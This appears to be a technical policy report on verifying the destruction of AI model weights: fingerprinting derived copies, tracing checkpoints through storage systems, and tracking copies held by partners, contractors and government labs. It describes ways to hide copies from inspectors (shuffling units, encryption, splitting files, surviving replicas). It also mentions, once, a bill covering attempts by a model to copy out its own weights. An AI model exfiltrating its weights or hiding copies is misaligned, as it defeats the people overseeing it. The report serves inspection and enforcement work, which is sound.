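A cryptographic hash is a short number that software calculates from the contents of a file. The common standard SHA-256 produces 256 bits from any file, even 14 TB of weights. Identical files always have the same hash. Changing one bit of a file unpredictably changes about half the bits of its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. An inspector who finds a file whose hash matches that of a known checkpoint can therefore treat the two as identical without running either.

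A hash mismatch shows only that the files differ somewhere. Flipping the last bit of one weight would take a second and give a working model with a new hash. The hash can also change when no one is trying to hide a copy. The merged files that ByteDance's evaluation system writes would not match the original checkpoint. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, conversion to GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, changes the order of some rows of weights in Llama-type models. A verifier could put the weights into a standard order before hashing them, but this would not help with compression or further training, which change the weights' values.

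Hashes can still link a derived copy to its source if the developer records the conversion as it happens. In the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built, protected hardware computes hashes of the files that go into and come out of an operation such as fine-tuning or compression, then signs the result. This added less than 11 per cent to the running time of common operations. With such records, and hashes supplied in advance, a verifier could trace which of a developer's declared files were derived from which others. The records would not cover any conversion that the developer ran on an ordinary machine.

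### Inferring descent from the weights

Model fingerprinting detects signs that one model descends from another, using features that survive ordinary changes. It works on weights because training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random starts and two sets of text. Models with the same start had recognisably related weights even if they were trained on different text, but models that shared only the text did not.

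The simplest comparison treats the weights of two models as lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity, Σaᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖‖b‖). This is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Their tool reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, always from the same positions, and combines this score with three other measures. They tested it on public models whose publishers had documented their parentage, including fine-tunes, models that had undergone long further training, and a merge. It identified the correct parent for all 13 models in the scored test. In a separate trial, it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had stacked layers copied from Mistral to make a deeper model.

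Anyone can defeat cosine similarity by shuffling a model's internal units and rearranging the connected weights to match. The model still gives exactly the same answers, but the lists no longer line up. To get around this, Zhang and Goldstein calculate the rotation that best maps one model's table of word representations onto the other's, then look for the reordering of units that best explains that rotation. If the table has n columns and the reordering scores c, where a perfect fit scores n, the probability of a fit this good between unrelated models is at most about n! × e^(−c²/2). For n = 1,024 and a mediocre fit of 0.4n, this bound is around 10^(−33,800).

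Their method made no errors on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 variants of seven base models, including fine-tunes and merges (Shao, Li and colleagues, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2025). It also identified which Mistral layers had gone into SOLAR. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to part of a Llama model, its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 54 per cent to 26, about what guessing would give, yet the fit was still above 99 per cent of the maximum. An evader who relied on noise would therefore ruin the model before hiding its origin. The same result means that a match does not prove that the file still works, so a verifier who finds a related model has to test its abilities separately.

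A match doesn't prove descent either. Two models that began from the same random numbers would match even if neither came from the other, and if one did, the method can't show which. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that older methods often failed to distinguish different-sized models in the same series from unrelated models. That confusion is harmless for a destruction order, because separately trained models aren't copies, even if they belong to the same series. The same methods gave high scores to models with a shared base, which are the ones that matter for the order.

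### Inferring descent from behaviour

If the verifier can run the suspect model and see its internal values, it can compare how the suspect and the original process the same text. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) feed a model 200 short texts and measure how strongly each layer changes the numbers passing through it. They tested the method on 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, and it correctly classified every pair as related or unrelated. Three older methods, which compare the internal values directly, wrongly matched 71 to 100 per cent of unrelated pairs, because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways.

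Often the verifier can only ask the suspect model questions. For such cases, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use the fact that models derived from another model repeat its mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they pick 40 that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does, and put them to the suspect. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the original matched the original's answers on 39 of the 40, while an unrelated model matched them on 10. They ran the test on 770 pairs of models, covering much the same kinds of alteration. They assumed that nobody had adapted the suspect to evade the test, and they advise against using it as the sole basis for enforcement.

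*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether a model descends from a particular training run. A model retains recently seen text slightly better than text from early in the run. If the developer shuffled its data at random, only a model descended from that run should predict later passages systematically better than earlier ones, and a verifier can calculate the chance of a false match exactly. The paper also reports strong evidence that the makers of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model widely used in research, trained it on a different version of the data from the one in its documentation, so a verifier shouldn't assume that an honest developer's records are right.

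| Method | Access to the suspect | What the verifier needs from the original | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | The file | Its hash | Misses every altered copy |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Parts of the weight file | Sampled weights, about 1.5 MB | 0 of 13 relatives missed, 0 of 107 false matches |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Weight matrices, sometimes only one | The matching matrices | None on LeaFBench |
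| Tang and colleagues | Internal values of the running model | A fingerprint of about 0.3 MB | 0 of 98 relatives missed, 0 of 672 false matches |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text answers | 40 questions, chosen using the original's token probabilities | 12.2% of relatives missed at a 1% false-match rate |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many text answers | The order of the training data | Weaker evidence (p above 10⁻⁸) for 6 of more than 40 relatives |

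The perfect scores come from small samples. A test that finds no false matches among 107 pairs could still have a false-match rate of nearly 3 per cent. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so even a 1 per cent rate would flag about 29,000 unrelated models in a search of the whole site. Most of the models in these studies also had 14 billion parameters or fewer, though Zhang and Goldstein included a few very large ones.

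Besides adding noise, a developer can hide a copy by changing it extensively. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, point out that such changes can make a real descendant behave too differently to be recognised. Encrypting the checkpoint is simpler. It then looks like random data, and none of these methods will work until the verifier has the key. Planting a secret mark in the weights beforehand helps only partly. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that such marks survive compression to 4 bits but fade as someone merges the model with an unmarked one.

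Weight-based methods cannot detect distillation, because the student and teacher share no weights. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues class a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs as a relative of Mistral. That classification would not help a verifier find descendants of the DeepSeek model.

All these comparisons need something from the original model, so the verifier must collect the model's fingerprints before it is erased. These fingerprints are small and can't be used to run the model. One version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' test works on a few hundred words of saved text, but it is less suitable because it requires retraining the end of the run from an intermediate checkpoint, which the order would also have destroyed.

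### How broad an order should be

If a court limited its order to exact copies, the developer would know precisely what to erase, which is important when the penalties are heavy. An inspector could check each file by its hash, and no customer would lose a product. But the developer could lawfully keep the 4-bit copies on the evaluation clusters and any checkpoint with one altered bit. The court could also list the other versions it knows about, but a list can easily miss one, as the June 2026 order apparently missed Mythos Preview.

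The alternative is to cover everything descended from the weights, much as American consumer-protection orders use the broad term "Affected Work Product". This closes the gap but harms people who have done nothing wrong. Monarch-7B is a merge of three models in shares of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, and another model, AlphaMonarch-7B, descends from it. If a court ordered one of the three parents destroyed, both later models would have to be destroyed too, along with the work of everyone else who contributed to them. Many owners would not know that the order applied to them, since over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. A developer could also lose its current product if it had trained that product from the model named in the order.

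Owners of fine-tuned versions would keep their data and code, and could repeat their work on another base model for far less than the cost of training a frontier model. Money can make up for their loss, whereas a surviving copy of a dangerous model could defeat the purpose of the destruction order. The case for destruction is weaker for merges, whose makers may have no substitute for the missing parent model, and weaker still for descendants that have lost the dangerous ability, since destroying those achieves nothing.

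The fairest rule is probably to presume that every descendant of the weights is covered and let its holder apply for an exemption. The holder would have to show, in tests run by the verifier, that the file lacks the abilities that prompted the order and that nobody could easily restore them. The second is harder to show, because fine-tuning that seems to remove an ability may only suppress it, and a little more training can sometimes bring it back. The verifier would therefore have to try to restore the abilities by retraining the model before letting anyone keep it.

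## Where a training system stores its checkpoints

A training system copies each checkpoint from the GPUs first to memory in the same machine, then to a neighbouring machine, then to storage that the whole cluster shares, and often to another data centre. Each further copy protects against the failure of a larger part of the system. Software makes nearly all of these copies automatically, so the engineers running the training may not know how many there are. To find them all, an inspector has to trace the copies from the GPUs through each of these places.

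### From GPU memory to shared storage

Lockwood gives rough timings for a 500 GB checkpoint on a large cluster.

| Where the copy goes | Time to write it | How often | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the same machine | 1 second | Every step | A crash of the training job |
| Solid-state drive (SSD) of a neighbouring machine | 10 seconds | Every tenth copy | Failure of the machine |
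| Shared storage | 1 to 2 minutes | Every 10 minutes | Failure of the cluster |

Only the first copy makes the GPUs wait. The others happen in the background while training continues.

Faster storage tends to produce more checkpoints, because the best interval between saves shrinks as each save gets quicker. In Epoch AI's model, each save takes c seconds and each of g GPUs fails at a rate of λ per second. Saving every t seconds then wastes a fraction c/t of the run on saves and about gλt/2 on repeating lost work, and the total is lowest at t = √(2c/gλ). For Meta's Llama 3.1 run, which used 16,384 GPUs and needed about 2.5 seconds per save, the best interval is about four minutes. Epoch AI estimates that copying the data to other GPUs' memory would take 0.32 seconds, which would cut the best interval to 84 seconds.

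Google DeepMind similarly kept spare copies of its Gemini models in the memory of other machines. Epoch AI's calculations assume up to four copies of each GPU's data, because losing all four at once is extremely unlikely. Copies in memory are the easiest for an inspector to deal with, because the next save normally overwrites them and they disappear soon after a machine loses power.

SSDs keep their contents when the power is off, so they need more attention than memory. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that backs up each machine's slice of the checkpoint to a partner machine, using both memory and SSDs. The system removes a whole group of machines when it can't tell which one is faulty, so it chooses partners from different groups. It removed machines in 223 incidents during two runs on 9,600 GPUs, lasting three months and one month. In another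 case it removed six machines, and it took several days of testing to find that only two were defective.

A removed machine's drives may still hold slices of the model. No single machine of the 1,200 holds a usable copy, but a repair room full of removed machines might hold most of one. An inspector should therefore ask for a list of removed machines as well as those now in use.

Google sells a system that works in much the same way. *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025) explains that the training job writes to what looks like one folder on the local machine. A program called the Replicator then copies the data to a nearby machine and to one further away in the cluster, and backs up selected checkpoints to Google's Cloud Storage. There may therefore be four copies of a checkpoint, though the engineer sees only one. To keep the cluster from filling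 up, the Replicator deletes older checkpoints from it once every machine has saved the newest one, except any that it is still backing up. It does not delete the backups in Cloud Storage.

*TierCheck* (2026) describes a research system that frequently saves small files of the changes between checkpoints. It saves full checkpoints less often and moves them to more durable storage. To recover, it loads a full checkpoint and replays the changes made since. The files of changes are useless without the full checkpoint they build on, so an inspector could concentrate on the full checkpoints.

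Some shared storage is a parallel file system, such as Lustre, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write them at once. Another form, object storage, keeps whole files under names in containers called buckets, and replaces a file instead of editing it. Lockwood reports that most of the largest AI clusters he works on have no parallel file system, because object storage is cheaper and fast enough once local drives have absorbed the initial burst of writes. But Google still promotes a Lustre service for checkpoints (Agarwal and Khan, *Storage innovations to accelerate your AI workloads at Next '26*, 2026). Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025) reports that OpenAI writes the state of its training runs to object storage every few minutes. Knowing one developer's storage layout is therefore of limited help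 in searching another's.

### Replication and erasure coding

ByteDance keeps its checkpoints in the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), free software that pools the drives of many servers and by default stores three copies of each file. Chen and colleagues examined five large training jobs at the company, on clusters of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs. The jobs saved a checkpoint of between 1 and 10 TB every 200 or 500 steps.

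A training system stores each checkpoint in small pieces. Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Architecture* explains that the Hadoop file system (HDFS) cuts each file into blocks, typically of 128 MB, and spreads them over many storage servers. A central server, the NameNode, keeps the directory of files and tracks which servers hold which blocks. HDFS normally keeps three replicas of each block, two on different servers in one rack and the third in another rack. A 5 TB checkpoint becomes about 37,000 blocks, or 112,000 counting all the replicas, so no single drive holds all of it.

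When someone deletes a file, the NameNode removes it from the directory and has the storage servers delete its blocks. It can send instructions only in reply to a server's check-in, so a server that is switched off gets none and keeps its blocks.

If a server doesn't contact the NameNode for more than about ten minutes, the NameNode marks it as dead and has other servers make new replicas of whatever it held. Suppose a technician removes a server for repair on Monday. By Tuesday the cluster again has three replicas of each of the server's blocks, and the removed server still holds a fourth. If the developer deletes the checkpoint on Wednesday, the fourth replica survives. The NameNode would probably order its deletion if the server rejoined the cluster, but that won't happen if the server is discarded.

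Some files have far more than three replicas. When a job restarts, thousands of GPUs try to read the same few files at once, and the queue delays them all. ByteDance's engineers now have HDFS make extra replicas of those files beforehand, 64 for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs and 128 for one of 20,000. The extra replicas expire after the job starts.

Most of a ByteDance model is in files that only a few GPUs read, and those keep their normal three replicas, so ByteDance doesn't have 128 copies of its models. The busiest files are mostly metadata and the few sets of weights that every GPU needs, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers. However, HDFS replicates whole files, so if the training software has packed one of these sets of weights into the same file as a large slice of the model, the slice gets the extra replicas too.

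Erasure coding offers protection similar to that of three replicas but uses half the space. (An "erasure" here is a missing piece of data, not a deliberate deletion.) In the simplest version, the system stores two numbers and their sum on three separate drives. If one drive fails, the system can calculate its contents from the other two. Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Erasure Coding* describes a standard setting that takes six blocks of data and calculates three more, called parity blocks. Any six of the nine are enough to rebuild the rest. Six blocks of data take up nine blocks of space, compared with 18 under triple replication.

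Someone has to destroy at least four of the nine blocks in a group to make it impossible to rebuild. Even then, up to five of the six data blocks may survive, and anyone can read those without decoding. HDFS reports a replication factor of 1 for every file it stores this way. An inspector could easily take that to mean one copy on one machine, when the file is spread over at least nine machines.

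Under either method, if an inspector started by shredding drives, the system would treat the losses as hardware failures and rebuild the missing blocks elsewhere. The developer should therefore delete the files from the directory first, so that nothing triggers a repair, and deal with the drives afterwards.

### Snapshots, trash folders and caches

A snapshot records what a set of files looked like at one moment, so that staff can recover from a mistake. HDFS can take one almost instantly because it copies no data. It records only which blocks made up each file, according to Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Snapshots*. If someone later deletes a checkpoint, it disappears from its folder, but its blocks remain for as long as a snapshot refers to them. Any user with permission can still copy the file out through a hidden path containing ".snapshot".

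An HDFS folder can have up to 65,536 snapshots at a time, and one is enough to preserve a checkpoint. HDFS refuses to delete a folder that still has snapshots, which gives staff some warning, but it lets them delete the files inside without any.

HDFS can also have a trash folder for each user. If an administrator has turned this on, a file deleted with the usual command moves to the trash for a set period, during which the user can move it back. After that period, the NameNode removes the file from the directory, and the servers may take a while longer to free the space.

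Caches hold temporary copies of data close to where a system needs it. In a 2026 account of its storage, Meta describes two. The first is used when hundreds of GPUs load a model or a checkpoint at the same time. Meta's software keeps the popular data in spare memory on the GPU machines, which pass it to one another. This cache serves 80 per cent of requests on average. The second stores the addresses of popular files, and an inspector can ignore it because it contains no weights.

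Meta uses its other arrangement for training data. It keeps the master copy on hard disks in a worldwide store, and temporary copies in the memory and flash drives of GPU machines and on flash storage in the same region. The regional copies stay for a set time, or until the system needs the space. An order to destroy a model would not normally cover training data, so searchers could leave these copies alone once someone had confirmed that they held nothing else. That would save a lot of work, since training data can be enormous, and one of the ByteDance jobs used 6 petabytes.

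Google's Rapid Cache can hold checkpoints in the same zone as the AI chips. A newer option fills the cache when the developer writes a file, rather than when someone first reads it. Agarwal and Khan report that this makes restoring a checkpoint up to 2.2 times faster. A new checkpoint can therefore have a second copy from the moment the developer saves it. *High performance storage innovations for your AI workloads* (Agarwal and Khan, 2025) mentions that Anthropic was using an earlier version of the cache in 2025.

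A well-built cache stops serving a file once the original is gone, but the data may stay in memory or on flash until something overwrites it. Restarting the machines clears a checkpoint cached in memory. If the checkpoint is cached on flash in a cloud provider's building, the developer can't inspect the drive and has to rely on the provider.

### Copies in other data centres

Developers copy checkpoints out of the data centre where training takes place mainly for use elsewhere or as protection against a fire or a long power cut. Epoch AI considers remote copies necessary for that protection, however many copies the cluster keeps in memory.

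At ByteDance, most routine checkpoint movement comes from evaluations, which it runs about every 1,000 steps, often at another site. Chen and colleagues give sizes for one large model that handles text, images and video. A single evaluation read 2.6 TB from the training site, then wrote a merged version of 1.7 TB and a rearranged version of 1.4 TB at the evaluation site. The traffic was about 50% larger than the merged file, probably because HDFS had to read large blocks to fetch small pieces of the model. An inspector who estimated the size of a copy from network records would have overestimated it.

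The merge alone took two hours, so the engineers sped up the process. HDFS now starts sending the checkpoint to the evaluation site as soon as the training job begins to save it, and stores the shards there. This leaves more copies behind, because the evaluation site can hold the same weights in three forms at once: the original shards, the merged version and the rearranged version.

ByteDance ran 3,589 evaluations in 30 days across 19 training jobs, or about 189 per job, which is about one every four hours for each job. To locate every copy of its model at a given time, a developer would need to know which evaluations had finished and whether anyone had deleted the checkpoint copies they used.

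OpenAI moves data over longer distances. According to Microsoft, it uses several supercomputers in different Azure regions and copies data directly between regions or between "tenants" (separate customer accounts). Azure has more than 70 regions, and an OpenAI manager says the company can move data to any of them to use idle GPUs. Microsoft's account doesn't distinguish training data from checkpoints, but OpenAI could use the same method to copy checkpoints.

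OpenAI has also made its storage easier to search, though for other reasons. Azure once limited the size of a storage account, so 1,000 petabytes of data might have needed ten accounts, and staff had to remember what was in each. One account can now hold all of it. Microsoft's *Beyond boundaries the future of Azure Storage in 2026* says the company offers the same large accounts to all business customers. An inspector could list the contents of one account more easily than those of ten, provided that it is the only one.

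Meta used to replicate data in its object storage around the world by default. It has since built a version that can run within one region and deployed it next to its GPUs in every region where it does AI work. Newer checkpoints may therefore be in fewer places than older ones, depending on the settings.

Deleting the original often leaves the remote copy untouched, because remote copies are kept partly to protect against accidental or malicious deletion. AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* describes the rules for S3, Amazon's cloud object storage. An ordinary delete request on a bucket set up for replication only adds a marker that hides the file. In the current version of the replication settings, S3 doesn't copy this marker to the other region unless the customer has asked for it. A customer can permanently delete one version of a file by naming that version, but S3 never applies that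 deletion to the replica. If the original had a retention lock, which prevents deletion for a fixed period, the replica has the same lock.

If a customer changes the bucket that receives replicas, S3 doesn't send the existing files to the new one. Their replicas stay in the old bucket, which the current settings no longer list. An inspector who read only the current settings would miss them, so the developer should also hand over the history of its replication settings.

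Checkpoints can also end up in backups and archives. Developers move old data to cheaper storage that may take hours to read, and these copies can last for years because nobody has a reason to look at them. S3 can't replicate a file from its deepest archive classes until the customer restores it, so a file may have all its replicas or none, depending on when the developer archived it. A deletion can also take weeks to reach a backup.

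### An illustrative inventory

A run of 100,000 steps that saves a 5 TB checkpoint every 200 steps produces 500 checkpoints, or 2.5 petabytes, if nobody deletes anything. Evaluation every 1,000 steps adds 100 sets of files at a second site. The totals below assume that each set is as large as the ones Chen and colleagues measured and that both sites keep three replicas.

| Files | Number | One replica | Three replicas |
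|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoints | 500 | 2.50 PB | 7.50 PB |
| Merged versions for evaluation | 100 | 0.17 PB | 0.52 PB |
| Rearranged versions for evaluation | 100 | 0.14 PB | 0.43 PB |
| Total | 700 | 2.82 PB | 8.45 PB |

With erasure coding instead of three replicas, the full checkpoints would take up 3.75 petabytes. The table leaves out copies in memory and on local SSDs, shards waiting at the evaluation site, snapshots, caches, and anything in a third region.

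This run is also short. It would take less than ten days at the 8.3 seconds per step of ByteDance's large text model. A three-month run would make about 4,700 checkpoints, which would take up 70 petabytes with three replicas.

Under a 10 per cent limit on retraining, an order would cover the last 50 full checkpoints and the last 10 evaluation sets, each made up of a merged version and a rearranged version. That makes 70 copies of the model, or 210 counting replicas. The evaluation versions are two-sevenths of the copies but only about a ninth of the data, and they are the easiest to run.

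The retention rules change these numbers more than anything else. If the developer keeps the last ten checkpoints and every tenth one before that, 59 of the 500 remain, and the total with three replicas falls from 7.5 petabytes to 0.9. Keeping only the last two would take 30 terabytes. Storage costs give developers a reason to delete checkpoints, but OpenAI can roll a run back to an earlier point and try again with different settings, and it needs the checkpoint from that point to do so.

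Frontier laboratories seldom publish their retention rules, so an outsider can't tell which of these totals is closest. A verifier would need the written rules, the dates of any changes to them, and evidence that the software had followed them. A cleaning program that failed for a week during a run could leave hundreds of extra checkpoints.

The list should also include saved logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The same ByteDance text job saved them at every step, at about 2 GB per machine per step. Engineers use logits for debugging and often stop saving them once a run is stable. Logits are outputs and contain no weights, so they are not copies of the model. But they would be unusually good material for training a student model, because they show how the model ranked the alternatives as well as which token it preferred.

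### What the storage records show

A storage system's own records are the best starting point for a search. The most useful is the namespace, the directory of everything the system stores. In HDFS, the NameNode saves the namespace as a single file, which also lists the blocks that make up each checkpoint. A separate log records every change, including new files and changes in the number of replicas.

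An inspector can compare the checkpoints listed in the namespace with those the training settings imply, which number 500 for the run above. If the namespace lists 59, the logs should show that the other 441 were deleted. The names and times will usually show which checkpoints are missing, and the inspector can ask the developer about each one. Evaluation results are also evidence, since a test score for step 62,000 proves that a runnable copy of the model from that step once existed.

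The namespace also has limits. HDFS regularly merges the log of changes into the main file and can then discard the log, so the record of an old deletion may be gone. The developer chooses the file names, so an encrypted checkpoint stored as "video_backup_7" would attract no attention. Apache Hadoop's report of the differences between two snapshots of a folder can't confirm a deletion by itself, because it also lists a file as deleted if someone has merely moved it out of that folder.

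The replica map shows which servers hold each block. The NameNode builds it from lists that the storage servers send in, so it omits any server that is switched off or disconnected, such as the one on the technician's bench. Tracing a block from a drive back to its checkpoint is even harder, because a storage server keeps each block as a separate file and has no record of which checkpoint it came from. Someone who found a loose drive would have to identify the weights from the numbers themselves.

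HDFS stores a checksum for each block, a short number used to detect accidental damage. An inspector could search for matching checksums to find exact copies under other names without reading petabytes of data. Like a search by hash, this will miss any copy that has been changed, even slightly.

All of this takes longer when a developer stores a lot of data. Anthropic had more than 85 billion objects in Google's storage in 2025, according to Agarwal and Khan. Checking them at one per second would take about 2,700 years. Google has a service that searches the names, sizes and dates of objects across all of a customer's buckets, so an inspector could begin with the largest. This would find copies that nobody had tried to hide. But to hide a 0.5 TB copy of a model, someone could cut it into five million pieces of 100 KB each, which would make up 0.006 per cent of Anthropic's objects.

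Access logs record who read or wrote a file and when. Chen and colleagues logged every operation in their study, including the path, the amount of data and the time, to find out what was slowing training down. Detailed logging is therefore practical even at ByteDance's scale. A log can show when a machine read all the shards of a checkpoint, but not whether it loaded them onto GPUs or saved them to a USB drive, because the storage system records the same reads in both cases.

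Caches make the logs less complete. In Meta's system, a GPU machine can get weights from another machine's memory instead of from the storage servers. The cache handles 80 per cent of requests, so a log kept on the storage servers would miss most reads.

Amazon S3 activity can be recorded in two logs, server access logs and CloudTrail, and neither is enough alone. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that S3 delivers server access logs on a "best-effort basis" and may leave out some requests. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* explains that customers can check whether a CloudTrail log file has been tampered with, but can't do the same for server access logs. However, only server access logs record when S3 deletes a file automatically under a retention rule. An inspector who wanted to confirm that old checkpoints had expired on schedule would therefore have to use server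 access logs, which are easier to alter undetected.

CloudTrail also lets a customer log only some files. A developer could keep a complete and untampered record of the folder the inspector knows about and no record of another. The inspector should check when the developer turned logging on, and for which files, before drawing conclusions from a lack of log entries.

A storage provider's bills are a partial check on the access logs. AWS notes that its usage reports can include requests that never appeared in an access log. Because the reports come from the provider, they are harder for the developer to falsify. An inspector would probably notice several petabytes of unexplained storage on them but could easily miss a half-terabyte copy. When developers run their own storage, as ByteDance and Meta do, inspectors have no outside company's bill to compare with the logs.

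## Copies held outside the training system

Most copies outside a training system exist because someone wanted to use the model elsewhere. Researchers copy it for experiments, and the developer puts it on the servers that handle customer requests. Cloud companies, government laboratories and contractors may also hold copies, and some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The training cluster's logs show, at best, when a copy left. After that, an inspector has to rely on the holder's records, and a destruction order has to bind the holder or someone with power over the holder.

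| Holder | Why it has a copy | Who controls the copy | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's researchers | Experiments and safety tests | The developer | Storage logs, job records |
| Servers for customers | Answering requests | The developer | Deployment records, cloud bills |
| Cloud partner | Selling the model to its own customers | The partner, under a contract | The contract, the partner's logs |
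| Outside evaluator | Tests that need the weights | The evaluator, under a contract | Transfer agreement, transfer logs |
| Government installation | Work on secret or sensitive data | The government | Delivery papers, possibly classified |
| Contractor | Hosting or further training | The contractor and its own suppliers | Logs at each company in the chain |
| The public | The developer published the weights | Each person who downloads them | A download count at most |

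### Researchers' copies

Researchers need the weights themselves for many experiments, such as training the model further, compressing it, examining its internal values, or removing its safeguards to see what it could do without them. A project tends to start with a copy in its own folder and produce several altered versions, most of which would still count as copies of the model.

These copies belong to the developer, so an order addressed to the developer covers all of them, whichever employee made them. Finding them is harder, because folder names depend on whoever created the folders, and that person may have left. The best lead is usually the scheduler, the software that assigns GPUs to jobs. Any job that ran the model had to read its weights, and the job's settings normally give the path to them.

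Some research models never appear on any public list. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update on the break-in at Hugging Face that one of the models involved was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. An order naming only the products on sale would have missed it. OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype after the incident, but this only suspended it, since anyone with the key can restore it. Researchers had evidently been able to access the prototype until then, and encrypting the main copy would not have affected any private copies they might have made.

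### Servers and cloud partners

A service running on 10,000 machines, each with a 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model, would have 10,000 copies in GPU memory. If each machine also kept the file on a local drive to restart quickly, somebody would have to find and erase another 10,000 copies, totaling 5 petabytes, from those drives.

These copies are numerous but easy to list, because the operator's software must keep a record of which model each machine is running to send requests to the right place. An inspector could compare that list with the cloud company's bills for the machines. As in a training cluster, the machines most likely to be missing from the list are those that somebody has taken out of service.

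*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes two ways a developer can use a cloud company. The developer can rent machines and build its own service on them, or the cloud company can run the model as one of its own services, as Amazon does with Bedrock, Google with Vertex AI and Microsoft with Azure's AI services. A developer that rents machines can delete the files on them itself, but it has no physical access to the drives. If the cloud company runs the service, the developer may have to ask the company to delete the files.

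A developer that works with several cloud companies has to account for copies at each one. Anthropic keeps data in Google's cloud, and Amazon's cloud supplies Claude to the US military. An inspector looking for copies of Claude would need records from both companies, because neither could confirm what the other holds.

Cloud staff may be able to copy a model without logging in to the machine that runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider normally keeps administration tools that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services. Amazon designed its Nitro system to keep its own operators out, and a third party has reviewed the design, but outsiders generally find such restrictions hard to check.

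Encryption can give the developer more control over a partner's copy. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the server has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. The developer encrypts the weights before delivering them. A key service releases the key only after the hardware supplies a signed report showing that the protected area is running approved code. The server then decrypts the weights inside that area, because nobody can yet run a large model at a useful speed while its weights are encrypted.

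To withdraw such a copy, the developer would tell the key service to refuse further requests. Once the running servers had restarted, the partner could no longer use its stored file. If the service had logged its earlier key releases, an inspector would also have a list of every machine that had opened the weights. But the partner's copy would remain recoverable until someone destroyed the developer's key.

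The method also covers only the copies that went through it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to when the model is answering requests, and they warn that an insecure backup could defeat it. For models with dangerous abilities, they suggest that a developer might keep the weights in protected areas from the start of training, so that its own staff could never reach them directly. That would make the copies far easier to count, but it would also hinder much of the research that produces stray copies.

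### Evaluators and contractors

Outside evaluators can do much of their work through the developer's ordinary service, without receiving the weights. They need the weights for tests that involve further training or inspecting the model's internal values, but the developer can avoid making an outside copy by having them run these tests on its own machines. If the developer sends the files, the transfer agreement should set a date for erasing them, because evaluators have good reasons to keep them, such as repeating a test when someone disputes the result.

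Contractors are harder to deal with, because they have suppliers of their own. Fireworks AI, an American company, runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers, among them the coding company Cursor and the software company Notion. It has suffered two known breaches. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that somebody used the company's internal credentials in early October to get into customers' accounts. For a limited number of accounts, the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". (Secrets here are passwords and similar credentials.)

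The Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes the models as incomplete weights. These could be checkpoints from unfinished training, which might run well enough, or sets of files with missing shards, which would not run until someone supplied the rest. The models belonged to Fireworks' customers. The reports confirm that criminals got access to private model files at a company whose business is looking after such files, but they do not suggest that a frontier developer lost its weights.

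Fireworks discovered the intrusion on 6 October and began telling customers the next day. According to 林, its first notice said that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. Fireworks corrected this nearly five weeks later, on 9 November. If an inspector had asked in October whether any weights had leaked, Fireworks would have answered honestly but incorrectly.

The second breach came through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Attackers compromised that company and used it to reach the machines on 24 October (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A customer's data could therefore be on machines belonging to a company with which the customer had no contract. A destruction order addressed to the customer would have to go through Fireworks to reach those machines.

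Deleting the original data after a theft does not remove copies the attackers have already taken. When Fireworks notified Notion of the incident on 2 November, Notion sensibly cut the connection and deleted all its data in Fireworks' systems. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might already have had access to customer data.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would create a better record of such losses, at least for military suppliers. It would require companies supplying frontier models to the Defense Department to report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. They would also have to report attempts, including attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. The department would then have seven days to notify Congress. This would speed up reporting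 but not discovery, which was the slow part at Fireworks. The bill puts the duty on whoever develops or provides the model, so it might not apply to a cloud company further down the chain.

### Government installations

According to an article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, one of the company's leading models. By August the model was running on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories share Venado.

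For a delivery by hand rather than over a network, OpenAI's storage logs would show someone copying the weights onto a drive, but the rest of the record would be on paper, in receipts and visitor lists, and some of it may be secret. Once the files were on Venado, the laboratory could copy them between its machines without OpenAI knowing.

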